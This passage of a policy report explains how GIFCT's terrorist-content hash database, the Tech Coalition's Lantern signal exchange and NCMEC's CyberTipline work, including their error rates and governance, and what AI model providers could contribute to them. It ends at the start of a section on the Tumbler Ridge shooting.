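Suppose a moderator at a video site finds a terrorist group's recruitment film. The site computes a hash of the film and checks that the film fits GIFCT's inclusion rules. It then adds the hash to the database, with labels for the type of file, the group behind it and the behaviour it shows, such as recruitment. GIFCT staff can also add hashes.

A week later, someone uploads the same film to a file host that is also a member. The host hashes the upload, queries the database and finds a match. In the process described in GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report*, a human reviewer then confirms the match and applies the host's own rules. The host might delete the film, or leave it up if, for example, the uploader is a museum. The host can also record whether it agrees with the labels.

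Competitors can work together this way without agreeing on a definition of terrorism, but they need a rule for what goes into the database. GIFCT has widened its rule over time. It first accepted only images and videos from groups on a United Nations sanctions list covering al-Qaida and ISIS. In 2019 it added recordings that attackers make of their own violence, and later attackers' manifestos and branded propaganda in PDF files.

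Only GIFCT and members that have signed an information-sharing agreement can use the database. GIFCT says that nobody can turn a hash back into the original image or video, although a hashed phone number is much easier to reverse.

### How close a match has to be

According to GIFCT, the database holds both exact hashes, such as MD5 and SHA-256, and perceptual hashes. A member that uses perceptual hashes has to decide how similar two files must be to count as a match.

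PDQ, one of the perceptual hashes in the database, records a picture's broad pattern of light and dark as 256 ones and zeros. Two unrelated pictures usually differ in about half of the 256 positions. A recompressed copy might differ from its original in four positions, and a copy with a thick border and a caption might differ in 40. The match threshold is the largest number of differences a platform allows in a match.

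Suppose a platform receives 10 million pictures a day, and 1,000 of them are altered copies of pictures in the database. The figures in this table are invented to illustrate the choice of threshold.

| Differences accepted, out of 256 | Copies caught | Copies missed | Innocent pictures flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 600 | 400 | 10 | 98% |
| 30 | 900 | 100 | 300 | 75% |
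| 50 | 980 | 20 | 9,000 | 10% |

Loosening the threshold from 10 to 30 catches 300 more copies and flags 290 more innocent pictures, which a platform with enough reviewers might accept. Loosening it from 30 to 50 catches only 80 more copies and flags another 8,700 innocent pictures, more than 100 for each extra copy. A platform that deletes matches automatically needs a stricter threshold than one that sends them to a reviewer. A platform might also loosen the threshold for one video in the hours after an attack and tighten it later.

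The innocent pictures that a loose threshold catches tend to resemble the targets. For example, a football club's white crest on a black background may have nearly the same pattern of light and dark as a terrorist group's flag. A reviewer can dismiss such a match at a glance.

Correct matches can be harder to judge. A news programme may broadcast part of an attacker's video, and a human rights group may keep all of it as evidence. Both copies would match the database, but deleting either could be a mistake. In Ofcom's *Annex 7 summary of consultation responses*, one respondent calls terrorism content especially hard to identify, partly because reviewers need to consider the context to avoid deleting too much.

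Neither GIFCT's description of the database nor its annual report gives the thresholds that members use or the error rates that result. Each member decides how to use the database, so thresholds may vary.

### What the totals show about accuracy

At the end of 2025, the database held about 2.4 million hashes of about 408,000 distinct items: 329,000 images, 79,000 videos and 200 texts from PDFs. Each item had nearly six hashes on average, probably because members can hash one file by several methods and every re-encoded copy of a video has a new exact hash. The number of distinct items is therefore a better measure of how much material members have identified.

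Members had left feedback on about 2 percent of the hashes, or roughly 48,000. The vast majority of that feedback agreed with the labels and with the decision to include the item. This is mildly reassuring, but members chose which hashes to comment on and may have picked mostly famous propaganda that nobody would dispute, so the other 98 percent could be much less accurate.

The feedback also covers only whether an item belongs in the database. It doesn't measure how often perceptual matching flags the wrong picture or how many altered copies it misses. Members who set their thresholds too loosely could still get thousands of false positives a day, even if every entry in the database were correct.

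Many entries depend on judgement. About 92 percent of the hashes have a label describing behaviour, and three-quarters of those labels are for glorifying terrorist acts. Reviewers can easily disagree about whether a film glorifies an attack or documents it. Imminent, credible threats, where there is much less room for doubt, account for about 2 percent of the labels.

A random sample would be more informative than voluntary feedback. Suppose independent reviewers checked 2,000 randomly chosen hashes and found that 20 broke the inclusion rules. Their best estimate would be that 1 percent of the database, or about 24,000 hashes, should not be there. At five minutes per hash, checking the sample would take one person about 167 hours, or roughly a month.

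Obtaining the original files would be harder, because a reviewer can't judge a hash without seeing the item it was made from. Members delete originals when their retention periods end, but GIFCT describes removing the hashes as the members' choice. Some hashes may therefore stay in use when no one can check them any longer.

### Christchurch and Buffalo

On 15 March 2019, a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed the attack live on Facebook. Facebook said it removed about 1.5 million copies of the video in the first 24 hours, blocking more than 1.2 million of them during upload. Up to 300,000 copies therefore reached the site. People had cropped the video, filmed it playing on other screens and edited it in other ways, and Facebook found more than 800 visually distinct versions.

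These figures describe Facebook's own systems, so they are not a direct test of the shared database. But edited copies cause the same problem for both. By the end of 2025, the shared database held 90,772 hashes labelled as Christchurch material.

The attack also led GIFCT to create an incident protocol, now called the Incident Response Framework. GIFCT has activated it 35 times since 2019, including 14 times in 2025, when GIFCT and its members shared information about 113 violent incidents. Since a revision in September 2025, it has had three forms:

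| Type of activation | When GIFCT uses it | Do members share hashes of the attacker's material? |
|---|---|---|
| Perpetrator Content Incident | The attacker or an accomplice has recorded or streamed the violence | Yes |
| Digital Footprint Incident | The attacker was very active online but produced no media during the attack | No |
| Incident Advisory | Information is very unclear, or the event has no obvious end | No |

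The first type requires a formal decision by GIFCT's operating board. This protects against hasty labelling but takes time, and a live video spreads fastest at the start. Until someone has found and hashed the video, other members can't use the database to detect copies of it.

An earlier version of the protocol was in place on 14 May 2022, when a gunman used Twitch to stream his attack on a supermarket in Buffalo, New York. Twitch stopped the stream within two minutes of the first shots, but somebody had already saved it. The New York Times reported that a copy on Streamable, a video host, had more than three million views before the site removed it. Streamable is not among the services that GIFCT named as database users at the end of 2025. Faster hashing by members would not have stopped a copy from spreading on a site that didn't check the database.

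At the end of 2025, the database held 46,280 hashes for the Buffalo attack, 119,764 for a killing in Udaipur, India, and three for an attack in Louisville, Kentucky. A high count may mean that a video spread widely, that people edited it often or that members were thorough. It doesn't measure how many copies went undetected, because the database only has hashes of copies that someone found.

### Who can join and who decides

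TikTok joined GIFCT in 2025, eight years after GIFCT was founded. In September 2024, a WIRED investigation by Paresh Dave reported that the founding companies had disagreed over whether to admit TikTok. Two of the founders, Meta and YouTube, compete with it for the same users and advertisers. Whatever the founders' reasons, letting companies vote on a rival's access to a safety tool invites suspicion. Until TikTok joined, people who wanted to spread an attack video could use a very large platform outside the exchange.

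X, formerly Twitter, left GIFCT in the same year that TikTok joined. GIFCT said X wanted to focus on its own trust and safety work. X can still hash and remove videos on its own service, but it can no longer use the database to learn what members have found.

Member companies don't necessarily use the database. The annual report lists 23 companies and services that use it or are connecting to it, including Discord, Dropbox, Meta, Microsoft and YouTube. TikTok is not on the list, although the list may be incomplete.

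The most thorough outside review of GIFCT is *Human Rights Assessment*, which GIFCT commissioned from BSR, a consultancy on responsible business that kept editorial control. In it, Allison-Hope, Andersen and Morgan (2021) warned that companies using the shared hashes might remove too much lawful speech. They found that counter-terrorism focused disproportionately on Islamist material, a bias that a database built around a list of al-Qaida and ISIS groups was likely to reproduce. They considered limits on who could add hashes, ways to challenge and remove them, and a store of the original content. They concluded that a board made up of only the four founders was "not a sustainable model" beyond the short term.

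GIFCT published its response on 20 July 2021. Rasmussen (2021) wrote in *HRIA Response Letter* that GIFCT was already recruiting companies outside the United States and Europe and reviewing its inclusion rules to address the bias. In *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Preventing Terrorist and Violent Extremist Exploitation* (2021), GIFCT welcomed BSR's 47 recommendations as concrete actions and promised a human rights policy, which it later adopted. The inclusion rules now refer to types of behaviour as well as listed groups, and members can give feedback on hashes.

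Reform of the board took longer. Members elected Discord and Twitch to join Meta, Microsoft and YouTube on the board for 2026, which gives companies other than the founders a vote. BSR had recommended reviewing whether people from outside the industry should share in decisions, but an independent committee of 18 experts from governments and civil society still has only an advisory role.

BSR later wrote that GIFCT's consultations, explanatory video and detailed transparency reports had helped win stakeholders' trust in the database. BSR is well informed, but it has also worked for GIFCT, including on human rights training for members in 2025. More importantly, stakeholders may trust the database without knowing its error rate.

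GIFCT requires its members to handle appeals, so if a platform removes someone's post after a match, that person can appeal to the platform. But a successful appeal does not automatically change the database. The platform would have to leave feedback, and the member that added the hash would have to decide to remove it. Until then, other members could keep matching the hash and removing the person's video.

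The annual report gives no number for appeals, reversals or hashes removed. It gives about 123,500 as both the number of hashes members added in 2025 and the growth of the database since the previous report. Both can be right only if members removed very few hashes, or if the first figure already subtracts removals. The published figures don't show which is true, though the number of removals would be one of the best available clues to how often members find mistakes.

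Errors will matter more if more services adopt hash matching. Ofcom's *Statement* (2025), updated on 16 November 2026, recommends that certain online services in Britain use hash matching to detect terrorism content. According to Murray's *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice* (2026), the responsible minister laid the necessary code changes before Parliament the same day. The recommendation still has to complete the parliamentary process. The respondent who said terrorism content was hard to identify also pointed to a shortage of hash databases for it, so many services may turn to GIFCT's database.

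### What the database offers a model provider

Anthropic also joined GIFCT in 2025 but, like TikTok, is not named as a user of the database. Google, Meta and Microsoft, which also make AI models, are named. GIFCT says members use the database mainly to check content that users upload or post, so the list doesn't show whether these three companies check what people give to their chatbots.

A provider could do that without changing the database. Suppose a user uploads a terrorist group's poster and asks a model to replace the Arabic text with French. The provider hashes the upload, finds a match and opens the conversation for review. The provider may learn of the poster before the French version exists, and the prompt can help a reviewer distinguish a propagandist from a journalist who wants a translation.

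Sharing fingerprints works best for pictures and videos. Much of what people give a chatbot is text, and the database contains only about 200 distinct texts. The hash of a manifesto's PDF won't match the same manifesto pasted into a chat as plain text. In a working-group report on terrorists' use of AI, GIFCT (2025) lists rapid translation among the ways models help extremists spread propaganda, and the database covers that use poorly.

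New material is a bigger problem. If a user asks a model for an original recruitment poster, the result has no earlier hash to match. Perceptual matching may help if the model has only lightly edited a known picture, but it can't recognise a new picture that expresses the same idea. A live attack video also has no match in its first few minutes. Many people then share the same recording, so a hash becomes useful once somebody finds it, whereas a propagandist with an image model can use a new picture every time.

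Suppose he generates 500 different posters and posts each from a different account. A platform that finds one can hash it and block further copies, but the other 499 remain unknown. The model provider may have all 500 in a single account's history. If it confirms the misuse, it could add hashes of all 500 to the database, and members could then find posters that no moderator had seen. For newly generated material, a provider may therefore be more useful contributing hashes to the database than using those already in it.

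As with an output lookup, the provider can do this only if it kept a record, and no provider has one if the propagandist ran the model on their own computer. The provider must also show that the posters fit GIFCT's inclusion rules, which consider who produced an item, but it may not know who its customer really is.

Some dangerous uses of a model, such as planning an attack, produce no file that anyone would share, so hashes cannot help detect them. On 20 May 2025, an attacker in Pirkkala, Finland, stabbed several people and livestreamed it. GIFCT's members added 99 hashes of related material, which could help platforms stop the video. According to the working-group report, the attacker also reportedly used AI while planning or developing ideas for the attack.

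In *Closing the Gap*, Heath (2026) criticises the database for focusing on pieces of content and neglecting signs that someone is misusing a model. He also thinks AI-generated media can evade its hash matching. He proposes that GIFCT run a broader exchange in which AI companies, platforms and governments share signs of misuse, including the wording people use to get round a model's safeguards. Heath is close to the system he criticises, since he tests models for OpenAI and Anthropic as a consultant and a research network that GIFCT funds published his article.

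GIFCT's own members have asked for something similar. *Investigators Community of Practice Outputs Support Member T&S Efforts* (Gilmour, 2026) reports that investigators from member companies met during 2025 and concluded that GIFCT should look for suitable ways to share signals other than hashes. Extremists often move a potential recruit from one platform to another, so each company sees only part of the contact. GIFCT has drafted a new information-sharing agreement to allow more of this sharing, and it planned a group for 2026 on web addresses, audio and the routes people take between platforms.

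A web address is easy to add to such an exchange because it still points to content, while an account identifier or a record of someone's movements between services points to a person. A wrong hash can lead several platforms to remove a harmless video, but a wrong identifier could lead all of them to investigate an innocent person. GIFCT says it will consult human rights specialists on safeguards for the new kinds of sharing.

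## Sharing signals about accounts and behaviour: the child-protection exchange

Technology companies already share account identifiers to protect children. In 2023, after a two-year pilot, the Tech Coalition launched a programme called Lantern. A participant that catches someone sexually exploiting a child can share that person's email address or username, and the other participants can check whether they have an account for the same person. By the end of 2025, Lantern had 31 participants, three of them financial institutions.

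Hashes are little help against some of these crimes because there may be no file to match. Grooming, in which an adult builds a relationship with a child in order to abuse them, can consist entirely of conversation. Companies shared 2,375 signals about grooming in 2025, according to the Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025*. Of these, 2,283 were account information and only 20 were hashes.

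### Joining and sharing

The Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2023* lists what a company needs to join Lantern, including staff who can review signals by hand, published rules against child sexual exploitation, a privacy policy that covers sharing for safety purposes, and an appeals process. The company must also be able to report illegal activity to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) in the United States or a similar body. Police forces, governments, charities and researchers can't join.

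Existing participants review each application before the Tech Coalition approves it. The new company then signs a legal agreement with all the others and must complete training and a compliance review every year. One of the 26 participants in 2024 could not meet the compliance requirements and had to leave, according to the Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2024*.

A company may upload a signal only after a person has reviewed it. The law, the Lantern agreement and the company's own public terms must all allow the sharing. The signal must also relate to a breach of the company's rules against child sexual exploitation, and sharing it must be necessary and proportionate. A company could not upload the Ostrey Capital fraudster's email address to Lantern, however strong the evidence, because fraud is outside the programme's purpose.

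Every signal needs at least one label from a shared list. The list has separate labels for an adult who persistently contacts a child in inappropriate ways and for one who has introduced sexual content. Optional labels can record a payment, another platform involved or the number of a report to NCMEC. The required label helps investigators decide which cases to look at first, because a username alone doesn't show what its owner is suspected of doing.

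Lantern stores its signals on ThreatExchange, a system that Meta built for sharing information about threats and lets Lantern use for free. Investigators can search it on screen, or a company can connect its own software through an API. The company uploading a signal can share it with all participants or only with selected ones.

After a match, the recipient must investigate and find a violation of its own policies before acting. The Tech Coalition describes signals as "not decisions or conclusions", and Lantern does not trigger automatic bans.

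### From Facebook to Cash App

One case began when police asked Meta about a man involved in making and distributing child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Meta found attempts to arrange meetings with children in exchange for money, goods or services. The activity suggested a network that included people with direct access to children, among them a mother and a babysitter. Meta reported the case to NCMEC and shared signals through Lantern.

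Block, which runs the payment service Cash App, used the signals to find 18 accounts connected to suspected sales or purchases of CSAM. It closed the accounts and reported them to the authorities. Microsoft acted against several Xbox accounts. Police later confirmed that Meta's information had contributed to an investigation that led to several arrests. Meta had also reported the case directly, so the arrests may not have depended on Lantern.

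An account signal can connect a person's activity across services that hold different kinds of evidence. A hash of the man's pictures could not have led Block to the Cash App accounts, because a payment record contains no picture to match.

Account signals are also harder to check than hashes. A reviewer can look at a picture that matches a hash, but a $40 payment to a babysitter looks the same whether it is for childcare or abuse. The Tech Coalition acknowledges that Block would have struggled to recognise the transactions as exploitation without Meta's signals and context. Block made its own decision but relied on Meta's information to interpret its records. If Meta had identified the wrong man, ordinary payments might have seemed to confirm the mistake.

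### Nearly a million signals

Companies shared more than three times as many signals in 2025 as in 2024, but the number containing account information fell by 87 percent.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Web addresses | 141,923 | 574,702 |
| Hashes | 101,285 | 369,230 |
| Keywords and generative AI prompts | 367 | 32,729 |
| Account information | 52,761 | 6,941 |
| **All signals** | **296,336** | **983,602** |
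| Reported actions against accounts, content and web addresses | 244,207 | 76,928 |
| Companies reporting actions | 10 | 26 |

Account information made up only 0.7 percent of the nearly one million signals in 2025, so the total is a poor measure of how often companies warned each other about a particular person.

The 76,928 actions in 2025 covered 31,504 accounts, 17,778 pieces of content and 27,646 web addresses. The number of actions was 7.8 percent of the number of signals in 2025, compared with 82 percent in 2024. Lantern's accuracy is unlikely to have fallen by a factor of ten in a year, so the 2025 figure probably doesn't mean that more than nine in ten signals were wrong.

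The calculation fails partly because one signal can lead to many actions. During the pilot, the file host MEGA gave Meta web addresses that linked to CSAM, and Meta investigated and removed more than 10,000 Facebook profiles, Pages and Instagram accounts. A correct signal can also lead to no action, because the suspect has no account with the recipient or has already lost it. Reporting is voluntary, so the total leaves out an unknown number of actions. If a company bans an innocent person because of a signal, the total can include that ban.

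Suppose a platform receives 100 usernames. Sixty match nobody on its service, and ten belong to people it has already banned. Its staff investigate the other 30, ban 24, and later reinstate two after successful appeals. Dividing bans by signals gives 24 percent, but 22 of the 30 people investigated, or 73 percent, remain banned. The Coalition's 2025 report doesn't give enough information to calculate the second figure for Lantern, because it omits both the number of matches that companies reviewed and the number of bans they reversed.

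A small trial in 2024 came closer to measuring accuracy. One platform found offenders who kept opening new accounts, posting CSAM and telling people to contact them elsewhere under particular usernames. It sent those usernames to a second platform, which investigated and took action on 73.5 percent of them. These were unusually good leads, since the offenders had advertised the usernames. The published description omits the number of usernames and what the second platform found in the other cases.

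Signals shared with financial institutions produced fewer results. The Tech Coalition's *Integrating financial institutions into Lantern* reports that technology companies shared 1,935 signals in a pilot that ended in 2025, and that these helped trigger 108 investigations. That is about one investigation for every 18 signals, and an investigation may clear the person involved.

Matches with accounts a company has already banned may be better evidence that shared signals are accurate than new bans are. In Brazil, Meta investigated a 17-year-old who appeared to have coerced at least two girls into producing sexual images. Roblox and Discord used Meta's signals to find new accounts, but the signals also matched accounts that both companies had already removed. Those matches were not counted as actions, but they showed that the other companies had reached similar conclusions without Meta's help.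 The Coalition plans to count such matches in future.

### What AI companies could add

In 2025, companies labelled 5,641 signals as related to AI-generated or AI-altered material, up from 327 the year before. All of them came from social media companies, and all were web addresses, most commonly links to "nudify" services, which use AI to create fake nude pictures from ordinary photographs.

Other platforms can use such a link to block posts and advertisements for the service. The link doesn't identify the service's users or the pictures they make with it, but the company running the model may have the pictures and information about who made them.

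Some Lantern participants make AI models, despite the lack of signals from AI companies. Meta is one, but Lantern's figures classify signals by type of platform, so Meta's may all count as social media. Adobe, which has its own image generator, had joined but was not yet contributing regularly.

Lantern already has a category for keywords and generative AI prompts, which would suit model providers. Companies shared 32,729 signals in this category in 2025, but the published figures don't separate prompts from keywords. None of them appears among the signals labelled as AI-related, so many may have been code words that offenders use on ordinary platforms.

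Model providers can share prompts as indicators of misuse. Suppose one provider discovers a prompt that gets past its filters and produces abusive images. It shares the wording through Lantern, and a second provider searches its recent requests for the same words, reviews the accounts it finds and tests its own filters. The second provider may catch someone making new images, which have no earlier hash to match. The wording need not identify anyone, so sharing it puts innocent people at less risk than sharing their email addresses.

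However, prompts are easy to reword, and a search loose enough to catch paraphrases may also flag an abuse survivor writing about her childhood or a moderator asking what a phrase means. Some prompts are meaningless without the photograph the user uploaded with them. Others contain a child's name or school, which the provider would have to remove before sharing the prompt.

A social network without its own AI model can do little with a prompt except search for posts where people trade it. To help such a platform find an offender, the model provider would usually have to share an account identifier, a hash of the output or a web address. A category for prompts therefore cannot by itself close the gap between providers and platforms.

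The Tech Coalition's *Annual transparency report 2025* describes a template for reporting AI-generated CSAM to NCMEC, written by one of the coalition's working groups, which included leading AI companies. The template records the prompts, the outputs and any sharing on other platforms. A similar format could help companies inform each other, though they would need to leave out the abusive images.

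For 2026, the Coalition planned to bring more companies with AI products into Lantern and increase the number of AI-related signals. It also said it would start a working group where participants that offer AI services could develop good practice for sharing and using signals. It is unclear whether that group has started.

Lantern did expand in other directions. The Tech Coalition opened it to financial institutions in any country, according to its *Lantern expands to financial institutions worldwide*. TikTok announced its participation in September, according to Hutchinson's *TikTok commits to expanded child protection initiatives* (2026). It was TikTok's American branch that joined, according to 24matins' *Lantern accueille TikTok US pour renforcer la lutte contre les abus* (2026).

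AI companies take part in the Coalition's other work. OpenAI has a seat on its board, and Stability AI and the chipmaker NVIDIA joined in 2025, but membership does not include participation in Lantern. OpenAI also hosted the hackathon described in the Tech Coalition's *Initiate 2026* (2026). At the event, OpenAI helped companies test software for classifying harmful content, while Meta ran the sessions on Lantern.

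### Old leads and slow searches

The Coalition acknowledges that some Lantern signals are stale because they concern activity that other companies have already dealt with. It wants participants to share more recent cases and give several identifiers for each suspect, partly to reverse the fall in account information.

Sharing several identifiers makes a match more likely because people use different details on different services. If each identifier independently had a 20 percent chance of matching the suspect's account on another platform, sharing four would raise the chance of at least one match to 59 percent. But it would also reveal more about someone who may be innocent. The previous year's report emphasised data minimisation and smaller, better-quality uploads, so the Coalition will have to decide how many identifiers are enough.

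In 2025, only five companies connected to Lantern through the API, while 22 used the on-screen interface and four had not finished setting up access. Spending one minute on each of that year's signals would take one person about eight years of full-time work. Software can search for matches much faster and leave the matches for people to review. At the 2026 hackathon, three more companies used the API successfully for the first time, though only as proofs of concept.

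Fifteen companies shared signals in 2025, up from eight in 2024, but about half the participants shared none. Many companies report their results only in an annual survey. The Coalition wants them to record results in ThreatExchange throughout the year. This would also show sooner which kinds of signal are useful.

### When the signal is wrong

Before the launch, the Coalition commissioned a review of Lantern from BSR, the consultancy that also assessed GIFCT's hash database. BSR's *Tech Coalition Human Rights Impact Assessment of the Lantern Program* (2023) supports the programme's purpose but describes in detail how it could harm innocent people.

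A mistaken signal can make someone lose accounts on several services at once, and they then have to appeal to each company separately. Signals also lose context when they move between companies. BSR gives the example of a company that uploads every conversation containing a certain keyword. The recipients can't see the original conversations, so they may misinterpret what the people meant.

Lantern's main protection is that a company must manually review a signal before uploading it, and another company must do the same before acting on it. This should stop many errors, but only if companies follow the rule and have enough trained staff. BSR warned that some participants might act on signals automatically, especially if they feared legal trouble for ignoring them. The Coalition now requires annual training and compliance checks, and since 2024 it has required applicants to confirm in more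 detail that they have enough reviewers.

Vague definitions create another risk. BSR notes that people have accused LGBTQ people of grooming simply for discussing sexual orientation or gender identity. It feared that political pressure could lead companies to add material about transgender health to Lantern in the name of child safety. The Coalition responded with standard definitions and a rule that signals must concern sexual exploitation. Even so, one of its grooming labels covers "excessive compliments" and intrusive personal questions, so reviewers must still use their judgement.

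Governments may also request information from a shared database of suspects. In 2024, the Coalition adopted a policy of rejecting official requests whenever possible and otherwise disclosing only the minimum the law requires. That year, three participants told the Coalition they had received requests for information related to Lantern. The Coalition did not publish the outcomes.

Some suspects are children. BSR warned that Lantern could lead several platforms to punish teenagers for sharing sexual images of themselves. In a later review of AI-related signals, it observed that AI-generated CSAM may involve more underage offenders. Since 2025, companies have had to take extra care to verify that sharing a signal about a child offender is justified. They must give the signal a special label, and the Coalition helps them share it only with the company directly concerned.

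Losing access to financial services can do more harm than losing a social media account, so during the pilot financial institutions used a separate database and could receive signals but not contribute any. Technology companies could send them only cases with a confirmed financial component, such as a transaction.

BSR also pointed out that relying on Meta's system could reduce the Coalition's independence. The legal agreement lets the Coalition move Lantern to another host, but a move would presumably be expensive, since Meta currently provides the system for free.

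When the Tech Coalition announced Lantern, it had implemented nine of BSR's 19 recommendations and was pursuing or investigating the other ten. Lantern limits how long signals stay in the database, and companies removed 44,210 signals in 2025, including 453 containing account information. The published figures don't separate signals that had expired from those that turned out to be wrong.

BSR had also recommended that the Coalition look into outside audits and access for trusted researchers. The Coalition agreed, but its 2025 report mentions neither. Checking a random sample of the 6,941 account signals would give an estimate of the error rate, as it would for GIFCT's hashes, though the companies that uploaded the signals would have to supply the underlying evidence.

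## Reporting to clearing houses and the police

Lantern lets companies warn each other about a suspect, but police forces can't join it. They receive reports of child sexual exploitation through a *clearing house*, a central body that collects reports from many companies and passes them on. In the United States, the clearing house is NCMEC, which takes reports through its CyberTipline.

### From a company to the police

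US law requires companies to report suspected CSAM to the CyberTipline once they become aware of it on their services. The REPORT Act of 2024 extended the duty to online enticement and child sex trafficking. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts 21.3 million reports for the year, all but about 170,000 of them from companies. Just over 300 companies filed reports, and five of them filed more than three-quarters of the total.

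Suppose a man uploads a photograph of his neighbour's daughter to an image model and tries to turn it into abuse material. The model provider finds the request and reports it to NCMEC, which checks the files against known material, labels new ones and tries to work out where the offence took place. NCMEC makes the report available to the police there, or to US federal agencies if it knows the offence took place in the United States but not in which state. More than three-quarters of the 2025 reports concerned uploads from outside the United States.

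NCMEC also notifies companies that host images of a child, and it sent more than 172,000 of these notices in 2025. If the man has put the picture on a file host and the provider's report includes the link, NCMEC can alert the host, which may file its own report. If it does, NCMEC would hold both companies' records, and a shared email address or hash could link those records to the same man.

Whether police can act on a report depends on what the company puts in it. NCMEC calls a report a "referral" if it gives police enough to act on, usually details of the user, the imagery and a possible location for the child or the offender. It calls a report "informational" if it lacks such details or concerns a viral image that many people have already reported. A model provider can supply the account's contact details, the IP address and time of each request, the uploaded file, the prompt and the model's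 output.

In 2025, more than 10 percent of companies' reports lacked enough information to show where the offence occurred. NCMEC names 12 companies that had this problem in more than half their reports. Four of them offer AI models or chatbots: Amazon AI Services, Character Technologies, Invoke AI and X.AI.

Older kinds of platform also file poor reports. In April, Senator Charles Grassley published NCMEC's criticisms of eight companies that file large numbers of reports, according to The Washington Times (2026). Only 4 percent of reports from the dating app Grindr included a location, down from 35 percent a year earlier. TikTok sent pictures of adults and clothed children. Police closed 28 percent of Facebook's reports and 36 percent of Instagram's because the reports contained too little information to open an investigation. Federal law requires companies to report but does not specify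 what the reports must contain.

### Amazon's million reports

Amazon AI Services filed 30,759 reports with NCMEC in 2024, about 84 a day, and about 380,000 in the first half of 2025, more than 2,000 a day. All of them came from scanning training data, not from monitoring how customers used its models. Amazon collected images and videos from the public web to train the models and checked them for matches with known CSAM before training. It removed every match from the training data and reported it.

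NCMEC told Grassley that "zero reports submitted by Amazon AI Services were actionable" in 2025, so the police could not use them. The reports did not include the file, its hash or any explanation of where Amazon had found it. Amazon had no user to name because the material came from the web, but a web address would have let NCMEC ask the host to remove the file.

Most of the reports were also wrong. Amazon gives the full-year total as 1,098,047 detections. When people eventually reviewed them, they found that only 4,376 were CSAM and the other 99.60 percent were false positives. Amazon retracted those 1,093,671 reports.

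Amazon said it scanned "billions" of items, so even a very low error rate could have produced this many mistakes. It also said it deliberately set a loose threshold to avoid missing anything. That is sensible for cleaning training data, because losing an innocent picture out of billions does almost no harm. But Amazon was wrong to use the same threshold for reports that go to the police. Ten people spending one minute per item could have checked all the detections in about a year, and Amazon eventually did the review anyway.

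Amazon has since given NCMEC the web addresses of the confirmed material. The company says it has improved its detection and will include actionable information in future reports where it can. NCMEC saw significant improvements from Amazon, Grindr and X.AI in early 2026.

### One checkbox, several meanings

In July 2025, The New York Times reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 reports of AI-related CSAM in six months, compared with 67,000 in all of 2024. About 380,000 of the 485,000 came from Amazon, and none of those concerned AI-generated material. The public did not hear this at first. The article's headline described AI-generated images "flooding the internet", and the press release for a Senate bill cited the article as evidence that such material was multiplying.

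The confusion came partly from the CyberTipline form, which had a single checkbox labelled "Generative AI". According to NCMEC's technical documentation, ticking the checkbox meant that a company believed a file contained AI-generated content. Companies also used it for known CSAM in training data, known CSAM that a user had uploaded to a model, and text prompts with no image. An investigator would handle each of these differently. A newly generated image may show a child whom nobody has identified yet, while an old image in training data may not be linked to a suspect.

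Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher who had interviewed NCMEC and several companies about the problem, argued in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that the form should be changed. She wrote the letter in January 2026, on the day Bloomberg revealed what Amazon's reports contained. She pointed out that NCMEC had known about the ambiguity for at least a year. NCMEC had also published a blog post about the "alarming increase" without explaining what the checkbox could mean.

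NCMEC replied that it was in the early stages of a several-year effort to modernise its reporting systems, which would allow more detailed reports. It added that even with a better form, the detail in a report would depend on what the company chose to enter, and that Amazon had chosen to give none. NCMEC said it had learned of the false positives only that month.

Pfefferkorn blames both Amazon and NCMEC, which seems fair. Amazon could have explained its reports in a few sentences, and NCMEC had good reason to ask why they had risen 25-fold. A better reporting form would have prevented the misleading headline, but police would still have received a million false reports.

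Companies also often fail to flag individual files as AI-generated, though the form has let them do so since October 2023. By the end of 2025 they had flagged just over 11,000, while NCMEC's own staff had identified more than 158,000, according to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*. A platform may not know where a picture came from, especially if the picture has lost its provenance marks, but the company whose model made it has less excuse for not flagging it.

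### What the other reports contain

NCMEC has since divided the 2025 reports into categories, which it published in *The Work Never Stops* (2026). All the figures are rounded.

| What the report concerned | Reports |
|---|---|
| Amazon AI Services' reports | 1,100,000 |
| Other CSAM found in training data | 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM | 7,000 |
| Users uploading a file and adding text prompts to try to generate CSAM | 30,000 |
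| Users applying AI to a CSAM file, with no prompt in the report | 145,000 |
| Other exploitation, such as chat-based grooming | 3,000 |
| AI involved in some unknown way | 133,000 |

The categories add up to about 330,000 without Amazon's reports and about 1.43 million with them, which is still roughly 70,000 short of NCMEC's total of 1.5 million. Rounding is unlikely to explain that gap.

Pfefferkorn concluded in January that reports of AI-generated CSAM were "very low-volume". The 7,000 reports of people generating or possessing it support that conclusion. But the 330,000 reports linked to AI are nearly five times the total for 2024, even though the 2024 figure may include some of Amazon's reports. There was probably a real increase, though a much smaller one than the headlines suggested, unless companies just became more willing to tick the box linking a report to AI.

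The largest category after Amazon's, the 145,000 reports without prompts, is also the hardest to interpret. NCMEC counts them among 182,000 reports in which offenders possessed AI-generated CSAM, made it or tried to make it. In one place it describes the users in the 145,000 as altering files, and in another as using AI to "engage or alter" them. Uploading an illegal picture to a chatbot is a serious offence, but without the prompt it is hard to tell whether the user wanted a new picture or a description of the uploaded one.

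A few separate fields would remove most of this uncertainty:

| Field | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| Where the company found the material | Training data, user's upload, text prompt, model's output, public post |
| Whether the file is AI-generated | Yes, no or unknown, with the basis for the answer |
| What the model did | Refused, produced the material, produced something else, no model involved |
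| How the company detected it | Exact hash, perceptual hash and closeness of match, classifier, complaint |
| Whether a person checked it before filing | Yes or no |
| Where police or a host can start | Account details, IP address and time, or the file's web address |
| Status of the report | Original, corrected or retracted |

The first field should accept several answers, because one conversation can contain an illegal upload, a prompt and an output. Providers' software could fill in most of the fields from its logs. If the reports had included these fields, anyone counting them could have immediately separated out Amazon's as unchecked matches in training data. Congress could make the fields compulsory but allow "unknown" as an answer, so that companies don't delay urgent reports to complete the form.

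### The Tumbler Ridge account

Someone planning violence alone may post nothing in public, so a model provider may be the only company with a warning. OpenAI banned Jesse Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account eight months before she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on 10 February 2026. The 18-year-old shot two members of her family at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, before shooting herself.

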